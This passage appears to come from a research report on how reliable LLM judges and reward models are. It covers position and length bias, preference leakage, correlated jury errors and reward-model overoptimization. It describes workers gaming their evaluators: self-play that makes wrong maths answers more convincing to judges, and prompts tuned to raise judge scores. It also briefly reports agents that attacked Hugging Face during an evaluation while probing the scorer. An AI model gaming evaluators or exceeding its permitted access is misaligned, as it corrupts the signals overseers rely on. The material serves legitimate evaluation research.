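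A judge could therefore agree with two thirds of the MT-Bench votes without reading the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting the difference between human agreement and the surface predictor's agreement, which they call validation power. If 81% is a fair figure for human agreement on MT-Bench, a judge has only about 14 percentage points in which to show that it detects more than surface features. This figure is rough because the two percentages come from different subsets of the votes.

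RewardBench is designed to stop judges from succeeding by favouring long answers, but a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of the released pairs. RM-Bench does better because it presents each pair in several combinations of style, so a preference for one style helps on some versions and hurts on others.

Surface features may also be part of what people want. A longer answer often contains more useful information, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the MT-Bench votes reflect this or just a preference for length. They could apply a predictor from one dataset to another for only two combinations of datasets, and its kappa was low in both, at 0.157 and 0.109. The predictors seem to have learned largely patterns specific to particular datasets, and a judge tuned on one of those datasets could do the same.

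### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Editing an output avoids the problem of leaky labels, because the tester knows what changed. A valid judge needs invariance, meaning that harmless edits don't change its verdict, and sensitivity, meaning that edits to the target property do. Chen and colleagues measured both for scientific claims that might go beyond their evidence.

The experiment used seven kinds of edit that overstate a claim. Four widen its scope, for example by turning a result about adults over 60 into one about adults in general. Three make it stronger, for example by turning "may reduce pain" into "reduces pain". Control edits changed only the format, the tone or the order of the clauses. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked them, and a third supplied the judges, so no family checked or judged its own edits. Three annotators who didn't know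 which sentence was edited then decided whether one made a broader or stronger claim than the other. For 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim, at least two annotators agreed that they did, and the experiment dropped the other 42.

With cut-offs that kept invariance at 90% or more, the judges detected only 31.9% of the overstatements on average. They detected 38.3% of the edits to scope and 26.2% of the edits to strength. They detected 21.0% of the edits that removed a hedge such as "may." All seven judges detected a higher share of scope edits than strength edits, though the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.3 points.

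The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and the most sensitive of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to 56.1% of the overstatements. Leading models may well do better. The experiment also can't rule out length bias in these judges, because Chen and colleagues dropped the edits that added length after the annotators disagreed too much about them.

An even simpler test is to show the judge the same answer twice and ask which copy is better. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, did this with 102 items and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B. Neither model ever preferred one copy to the other. With neutral instructions, they chose the better of two different answers 82.4% and 87.3% of the time, respectively. Under stricter instructions, they still showed no preference between identical answers, but their success on different answers fell to 58.8%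 and 79.4%. In an earlier trial with the 32B model, strict wording had turned correct choices into ties. A judge can therefore pass the identical-answer test by declaring ties more readily, even when one answer is better.

Usami and colleagues then ran a larger trial with 485 items, in which another judge passed both tests overall. But on the 154 items that tested precise instruction-following, it picked the answer labelled as better only 37.7% of the time under the strict instructions, counting ties as failures. The overall pass would have been little help to a project that mainly needs instructions followed exactly.

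### Answer order and length

The order in which a judge sees two answers has nothing to do with their quality, so any team can reverse it as a control edit. When Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, early judges often changed their verdicts. GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 23.8%.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight newer judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead evaluators. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, with the newest, M2.7, at the top of that range. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, with a correlation of −0.957 across all eight, though this comes from a single dataset. Length bias followed a similar pattern, with a measured bias towards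 answers padded with harmless filler of 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 13% for the MiniMax judges.

A judge can wrongly pick a winner between two equally good answers because it prefers a position or because it prefers one of the answers. Usami and colleagues gave three judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the same position in both orders on 58 pairs and the same answer on two. Qwen2.5-14B favoured a position on 32 pairs and an answer on 27. Swapping the order exposes only the preference for a position, because a judge that prefers one answer picks it in both orders, which looks like a confident judgement.

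The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and declare a winner only if the verdict is the same. Randomising the order takes half as many evaluations and works well when a team averages over many comparisons, because the bias then helps each side about equally. It doesn't help with a single decision, because the order can still determine the verdict.

### Which upgrades made a better judge

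Yang and colleagues tested whether a newer or larger model is always a better judge. They used four datasets and the same eight judges, which were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the four MiniMax releases. They added GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for reference.

| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
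| PandaLM (general instructions) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (graded answers) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with the 4B version improved results on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%, and on Chatbot Arena. These were the only improvements between neighbouring models that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points, and none of those differences was significant even before the correction. On PandaLM, a Qwen3 judge almost twenty times larger than the smallest one was no better.

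Datasets of this size can miss small improvements, so the later MiniMax releases may still have been better. GLM-5.1 did best on LLMBar and MiniMax-M2.7 did best on PandaLM, so the choice of judge depends on the task. Replacing a judge with an equally accurate one can also change which outputs are accepted.

### Why repeated votes add so little

A judge model often gives the same response different scores when it is run more than once. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each response ten times, and about one score in five, often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. An obvious remedy is to collect several verdicts and take the majority, which is the idea behind a jury.

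If the errors were independent, this would work very well. A judge that is right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time by a majority of five votes. But if it misread an answer once, it will probably misread it again. Yang and colleagues describe this with an error correlation ρ, which is 0 when the votes are independent and 1 when the judge always repeats itself. In their model, the judge has a different chance q of being right on each item, drawn from a beta distribution:

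q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, five votes raise accuracy only from 80% to 80.7%. On most items the judge is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so more votes rarely change the result.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues estimated 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges and 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges. Their example is Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. It isn't the best illustration, because even independent votes don't help a judge that is wrong more than half of the time. Their predictions of jury accuracy in general are stronger evidence. The typical error was 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM when they assumed independence, and 0.8 and 0.4 when they allowed for correlation.

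Juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. The models may share misconceptions, and they all read the same prompt. A team should therefore check how often the models are wrong on the same items before paying for more of them.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. One pair, Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, reached 89.7% on LLMBar, 24.3 points above its first-round score. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so Qwen3-4B may just have adopted GLM-5.1's verdicts. The software also recorded any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened, so some of the improvement could be an artefact.

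### Choosing among answers to the same prompt

A judge with decent overall agreement can still be bad at picking the best draft, as Landesberg's best-of-four test showed. The judge, GPT-5 scoring from 0 to 100, recovered only 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The reference labels were stored scores from an earlier project, which are themselves only a proxy for quality.

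Ties explain much of this. The judge used only about 20 different scores on the 100-point scale. Even a judge that correctly rejects the two worst of four answers can lose most of the available gain if it ties the other two. In Landesberg's example, the four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gave the top two the same score and ranked them above the others, the expected quality would be 0.80 and the recovery 37%.

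In the best-of-two test, asking the judge which answer was better, instead of having it score each one separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of 7,000 pairs and raised recovery to 61%. When the separate scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't show.

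The 61% is somewhat inflated, since 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. With four candidates, the evidence is mixed. Pairwise comparisons with incomplete data gave a recovery of 51%, but when Landesberg compared every pair and accounted for token use, direct comparison did worse than scoring for both judges tested. Direct comparison also needs more calls. Four answers form six pairs, which takes twelve calls if each pair appears in both orders, while scoring takes four.

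Easy cases can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart. Rescaling the scores also raised the overall correlation, by about 23% on average across five judges, but left recovery essentially unchanged, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the answers can't change which one comes first.

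Some judges are better. On 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 among answers to the same prompt and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, compared with 0.23 and 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Judges related to the worker

A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own, which researchers call self-preference or self-enhancement bias. This bias is hard to establish because the judge's own answers might be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the other two also favoured some rival models. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bias was real. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard.

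A judge can also be connected to the model it evaluates through training data. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and the trained model can pick up the other's style. If the model that wrote the text then acts as the judge, it may favor the trained model's answers because they share its style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this preference leakage in their paper of the same name and distinguish three cases: the judge is the model that wrote the training data, one of the two descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

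Li and colleagues' main experiment tested the case where the model that generates the training data also acts as the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a smaller "student" model was trained on each "teacher" model's answers. The students were then compared in pairs, with their two teachers as judges. The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge than when the other student's teacher is. For example, if each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher judging and 40% with the other, its average is 50%. Its own teacher puts it 10 points above that average, which is 20% of 50, so the score is 20%.

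When the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, the average scores were 23.6% for one type of student and 27.9% for the other. For Llama and Gemini they were 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama they were only −0.1% and 1.7%. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, in which case a judge from another company isn't necessarily independent. The experiment shows that some judges disagree in ways that favor their own students, but because it had no human verdicts, it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is error.

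Li and colleagues report that leakage was worse when the judge and the teacher were more closely related, when a larger share of the training data was synthetic, and on subjective questions. All of this involves models from 2024, and the effect may be stronger or weaker in current models. A team can easily guard against it by choosing a judge from a different model family than the worker and, as far as it can tell, than any model that produced the worker's training data.

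Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, when judging answers to maths problems it could solve on its own, sometimes accepted wrong ones because they misled it. Having it work out its own solution first reduced the failures from 14 in 20 cases to 6, and showing it that solution as a reference reduced them to 3. A reference the judge writes itself would not help if the judge makes the same mistake as the worker, because the reference would contain that mistake too.

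### When competent raters disagree

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer, so a judge and a human can disagree without either being wrong. Chen's annotators disagreed about edits that made a description more precise. One annotator thought the added precision changed the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never did. That annotator agreed well with the others on everything else, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The instructions didn't say whether being more precise counts as claiming more.

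*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces variation in human labels to three sources. Raters may interpret the question differently, make careless mistakes, or find several answers acceptable but have to choose one. A team that takes the majority vote as the correct answer does not distinguish among these sources.

Forcing raters to choose one label can distort how well a judge model appears to agree with them. Suppose that 20% of raters think a comment is definitely toxic, 30% think it definitely isn't, and 50% think either answer is reasonable. If a fifth of the undecided raters choose "toxic" when they have to pick, the comment gets 20% + 10% = 30% of the votes and counts as harmless. If four fifths of them choose "toxic", it gets 20% + 40% = 60% and counts as toxic, even though the raters' opinions are the same in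 both cases. A judge model may match the raters' range of views exactly and still score lower because it resolves doubtful cases the other way, while another may score well because it happens to resolve them as the raters do.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or offering a "maybe" option with a clear meaning. The final version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings. The difference will be small for questions with clear answers, and is most likely to matter for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity, which people understand in different ways.

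The standard owner can settle some of these disagreements by making the instructions more precise, as Chen's team could have done about added detail. Others reflect real differences in what people want, so the team has to decide whose preferences count, which it can't do just by collecting more labels from the same raters.

### An audit for each use of a score

When a team compares two systems, people and the judge should compare the same sample of outputs from both. The team can then subtract the human win rate from the judge's. If people prefer agent A 52% of the time and the judge prefers it 58% of the time, the judge has a six-point bias towards A. Running more tasks would make the judge's figure more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Repeating the calculation for each kind of task is worthwhile, since none of Yang's judges was best at everything. The team should also randomize the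 order of the answers, use a judge unrelated to either system's training data, and log verdicts that the software couldn't read.

To test a judge that chooses among outputs, a team needs several drafts per task from the worker it will actually use, with human labels good enough to identify the best draft. The team should report how often the judge picks the best draft, how often it gives ties, and recovery. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile when the judge's scores correlate with the labels at roughly 0.4 among drafts for the same prompt. In a pilot with drafts from a single model and reference labels from GPT-5.2, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but in practice teams usually choose among drafts from one model.

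If the team instead accepts every output above a pass mark, it needs to know how often the judge accepts bad outputs and rejects good ones. Zhu's judge checked short science answers against checklists. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and overlooked 0.1% of those that were present, so a pass mark based on its scores would be too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist items produced 25 of its 85 errors, so the team could start by rewriting those five.

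When a score is used to train a worker, the checks on drafts still apply, because training algorithms also learn from differences between answers to the same prompt. The team should also list superficial changes the worker might learn, such as padding, extra headings or a more confident tone, and confirm that none of them raises the score. It should then introduce real defects and confirm that the score falls. Chen's judges missed about four out of five removed hedges, so a worker trained against them could overstate its findings with little penalty. Labels collected before training describe only the outputs the worker produced then, so people need to label new outputs at several points during training, including those with the highest scores.

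## Experiments in which the worker optimises against its evaluator

Suppose a judge model is right about 97 of every 100 patches that a coding agent normally writes, and its three mistakes are all to accept the same kind of bad patch. If training rewards the agent whenever the judge accepts a patch, this kind of bad patch gets the same reward as a good one, and it may be easier to write. Once it makes up half of the agent's output, the judge is right about only half of the patches, although the judge hasn't changed. Its accuracy on ordinary patches doesn't predict this drop. Researchers who study the problem therefore track quality with a second measure that isn't used in the optimisation.

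### The rise and fall of the gold score

Experiments of this kind need so many labels that collecting them from people would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of answers from a GPT-3 language model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised the language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

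One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. The pattern is much noisier for a single question than for the average, and the gold model makes mistakes too. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored one about a pothole highest, and the gold model scored it above the sponge.

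The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it depends only on the number of drafts:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two formulas for the gold score R, measured relative to the original model:

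best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly that benefit declines. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 drafts.

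| Drafts | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Generating 60,000 drafts would work about as well as generating four. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. β was smaller for larger proxies, so larger proxies withstood more optimisation. A worker with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Penalising the worker for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n did, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit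 for the other.

These models are now very old. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, so the experiment does not measure any difference between the gold model's labels and what users want.

### What more labels can buy

The 2022 experiment found that more labels helped, but it gave no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

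√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits the gain. More labels let the developer rank more answers, and the best answer improves slowly as the ranked set grows, just as the expected score of the best of n drafts rises slowly with n. Once K exceeds log M, the labels can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Developers with few labels should therefore stop optimising earlier.

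Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score followed the predicted curve closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). Curves that grew with M or with its square root fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, though, they couldn't distinguish the predicted curve from one proportional to log M.

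If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, as the rule states, increasing the number of labelled comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on best-of-n selection and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, so it still needs to be confirmed on workers that developers have actually trained, and with human labels.

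### Training on a judge's approval

A developer can avoid human labels by having a model judge its own answers and training it on the ones it accepts. This is a form of self-play, and the judge has no reference answer to compare with. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this method on school maths problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou ran two rounds of this procedure and used the correct answers only to measure the results. Zhou also switched off the worker's usual reasoning so that it would make many mistakes, which kept its accuracy to about 20%.

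On 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, while actual accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91% in the same run. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and kept everything else the same, the judge's scores didn't inflate, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. So the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method.

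Simple arithmetic limits how large the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth can become. If a is the worker's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − a. When the worker could reason normally and got 84% right, the gap was only 8.6 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play, so a small gap doesn't show that a judge can recognise mistakes. The danger is greatest on tasks near the limit of the worker's ability, which are often the ones people most want help checking.

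In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, another open model, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs. It also appeared without training, when Zhou generated 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and selected those the judge rated highest. Increasing the number of programs per problem from one to 16 widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share that passed hidden tests rose from 27% to 29%.

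Self-play apparently made the worker's mistakes more convincing in general, not just to the judge used in training. Two other models, neither of which was involved in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model.

### Revising outputs and prompts

A worker can also optimise by revising its output in response to a judge's comments. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested this on turning a picture of a table into HTML, the code behind web pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version and then revised it seven times, each time after a judge returned a score and a list of errors. Kim then scored each version from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the dataset's own HTML. Neither the worker nor the judge had access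 to these scores.

On 476 tables from financial reports, the average result fell from 0.792 to 0.772. On 272 tables from more varied documents, it hardly changed. For the financial tables, the best of the eight versions averaged 0.019 above the first, but the version the judge scored highest averaged 0.006 to 0.018 below the first, depending on how Kim broke ties. For the other tables, the judge's choices achieved only 20% to 28% of the possible improvement.

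A control experiment suggests that this damage to tables that had been right came from repeatedly asking for improvements, although it resembles over-optimisation. Kim repeated the loop with a general request to improve the table in place of the judge's comments. On the 99 financial tables that finished in both versions, the average loss was practically the same. In a further experiment, again without the judge's comments, Kim told the worker to keep the existing structure unless the picture clearly contradicted it. Severe losses fell from 3.6% of the financial tables to 0.8%, though the instruction didn't improve the average result.

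Some of the losses also reflect differences in formatting convention. The financial dataset puts section labels in an ordinary cell, while the judge preferred a heading across the full width of the table, and a reader might find that heading just as good. The average loss shrank or disappeared in later runs, so its size is uncertain. Kim's results are better evidence that the judge chose poorly among similar versions than that the worker learned to produce what it favoured.

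Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, optimised the worker's instructions instead, using questions from Swiss law exams. Over six rounds, the worker's model revised its own prompt in response to feedback on weak answers, and the researchers kept a new prompt only if it raised the judge's average score. They did this for four workers, once with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. On 2,541 new questions, scores out of 100 rose by 4.2 to 6.7 points with the lenient judge and 2.8 to 6.0 with the strict one.

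When the judges were switched, prompts tuned for the lenient judge transferred better than those tuned for the strict one. They gained 3.5 to 12.1 points with the strict judge, whereas prompts tuned for the strict judge gained 1.0 to 5.8 with the lenient one. For three of the four workers, the strict judge scored results from the lenient judge's prompts higher than results from its own. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. The strict judge's comments produced narrow rules tied to particular cases, while the lenient judge's comments produced a general structure for legal analysis. The study used only one judge of each type, so other differences between the two models could also explain the result.

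It is much less clear whether the legal answers improved, because every score came from a judge model. The researchers read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new ones more detailed, legally plausible and longer, but questions chosen that way can't represent the other 2,531. The gains with a second judge aren't conclusive either, because Zhou's wrong answers also did well with judges that weren't used in training.

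### A revision loop with no clear exploitation

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked for exploitation and didn't detect it. As part of a study of judge replacement, they had a model revise 40 research proposals six times each in response to a judge's comments. For comparison, 20 proposals went through general revision without those comments. The judge had no memory of earlier rounds, and the revising model came from a different family from the judge.

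The final versions had gained 0.30 standard deviations when the original judge rescored them with new random seeds, so the gain wasn't just due to lucky scores. Judges from another family rated the proposals revised with the original judge's comments only 0.06 standard deviations above those revised without them (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.30). Zhang and Yang found no clear relationship between how unusual the original judge's standards were for a proposal and how much of its gain disappeared under the outside judges (a correlation of 0.16).

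They conclude that the data rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more. Gains of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible. A gain of 0.25 would move a median proposal to about the 60th percentile, which could matter when many proposals compete for a few places. The sample was also small enough for results to be misleading. After nine comparison proposals, the judge's comments seemed to have a significant effect, but it disappeared in the full sample.

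The loop put fairly mild pressure on the judge. Zhang and Yang didn't test longer loops, an optimiser that shares its context with the judge, or small gains that build up over many generations of proposals. Their model also didn't learn from one proposal to the next, whereas self-play changed Zhou's worker itself. Zhou compared answers with the truth, while Zhang and Yang compared judges with one another, so they would have counted a flaw that every judge overlooks as a genuine improvement. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a worker learning to make mistakes that judges in general find convincing.

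None of these experiments trained a frontier model, so they can't show how often the most capable systems learn to exploit their graders during training. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### Which remedies helped

Zhou tested several changes to the evaluator on the wrong answers that the maths worker gave after self-play.

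| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| The original judge, shown the answer | 90.6% |
| A judge with 14 billion parameters | 76.6% |
| The original judge, told to recompute the answer | 71.9% |
| Three judges from different families, all of which must accept | 55.2% |
| The original judge, made to write its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| The original judge, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

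The third and fifth figures come from a sample of 128 problems, and the rest come from the full test set. The figure for three judges is from the most favourable of three runs. The three runs averaged 65%.

Adding judges helped little because they tended to accept the same mistakes. It helped even less when Zhou used the three judges' joint approval as the training reward. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge, which had no role in the training, rose from 56% to 85%. Any check for shared mistakes should therefore include outputs from the trained worker.

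Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer worked much better. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate then can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7%. The judge that Zhou merely told to recompute accepted 72% of wrong answers, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its calculation. When Zhou used the independent judge's verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented inflation, but the worker's accuracy at maths stayed roughly the same.

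This remedy requires a judge that can do the task itself. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out, while the worker, with its reasoning switched off, got about 20% right. On the programming problems, writing its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, widening the gap from 59 to 64 points, but it narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. The task also needs a final answer that software can compare exactly, which a legal argument or a maintainable patch doesn't have.

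An evaluator that is given a correct reference answer can compare the worker's output with it, so it doesn't need to be a capable judge. In Zhou's control experiment, rewarding the worker for exactly matching the correct answer stopped the gap between the judge's pass rate and the worker's accuracy from growing, though the judge still passed far more answers than were correct. But someone has to know the answer, and for open-ended work a reference covers only one of many good outputs.

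Hidden tests are the nearest equivalent for code. Zhou used them only to measure quality, and they exposed the gap that the judge had missed. That doesn't show how reliably they would measure quality if they were used as a reward. Even if the worker never sees the tests, a team that keeps whichever version passes the most is selecting for that score, and needs another set of tests for an unbiased estimate of quality.

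Refreshing the labels means collecting new ones on the worker's current outputs and training a new reward model before optimising further. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the benefit from its formula for reinforcement learning. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

With β = 0.25 and d = 4, for example, using four stages instead of one would add about 1.4. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. They also expect the formula to fail once the stages become too short. Fresh labels help only if whoever provides them can recognise the worker's new mistakes, so relabelling with the judge the worker has already learned to convince would probably achieve little.

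## Evaluator scores compared with expert review and later outcomes

Experts in a task can catch some mistakes that judge models share, and what happens when people use the output can reveal others. Few studies have collected either kind of evidence.

### Maintainers reviewing patches that passed the tests

METR's March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified compared automatic tests with expert review. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects, reviewed 296 AI patches and said whether they would merge each one. Five models had written the patches, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and nobody told them which patches came from people.

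The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, but many of the rejections were close. They put about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and divides each model's merge rate by it:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

A model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejections, although the maintainers never saw most of them. On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These figures imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers approved about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

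Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good patches that the maintainers rejected, but not for bad ones that they accepted. Among patches that passed the tests, they accepted roughly 40%. If they accept 68% of good patches and a share b of bad ones, then the share of good patches, g, satisfies

0.40 = 0.68g + b(1 − g)

If the maintainers never accept a bad patch, g is 59%. If they accept one bad patch in ten, g is 52%, and the adjustment makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap is large enough to remain after allowing for both problems, but its size is much less certain than a reader would infer from "24.2".

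The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the bug and others broke unrelated code, so the tests had missed the kinds of faults they are meant to catch. Other patches worked, but their code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

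Differences in taste don't explain the whole gap. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the adjusted scores were still roughly half of the test scores. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. But Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a large gap there could reflect either a strict maintainer or weak tests.

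Each agent had one attempt per issue and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks that better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, on old versions of the projects, and may have recognised some of the human patches. But they had instructions to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

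METR also converted both verdicts into a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes according to the tests and 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a comment by Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, that even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. Going from 8 minutes to 50 takes just over two and a half doublings, or 8 to 16 months at that pace. Newer agents may therefore already have reached 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard. But their test scores will have risen too, so the tests could still overstate what they can do.

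### Tests that reject good work and tests that accept bad work

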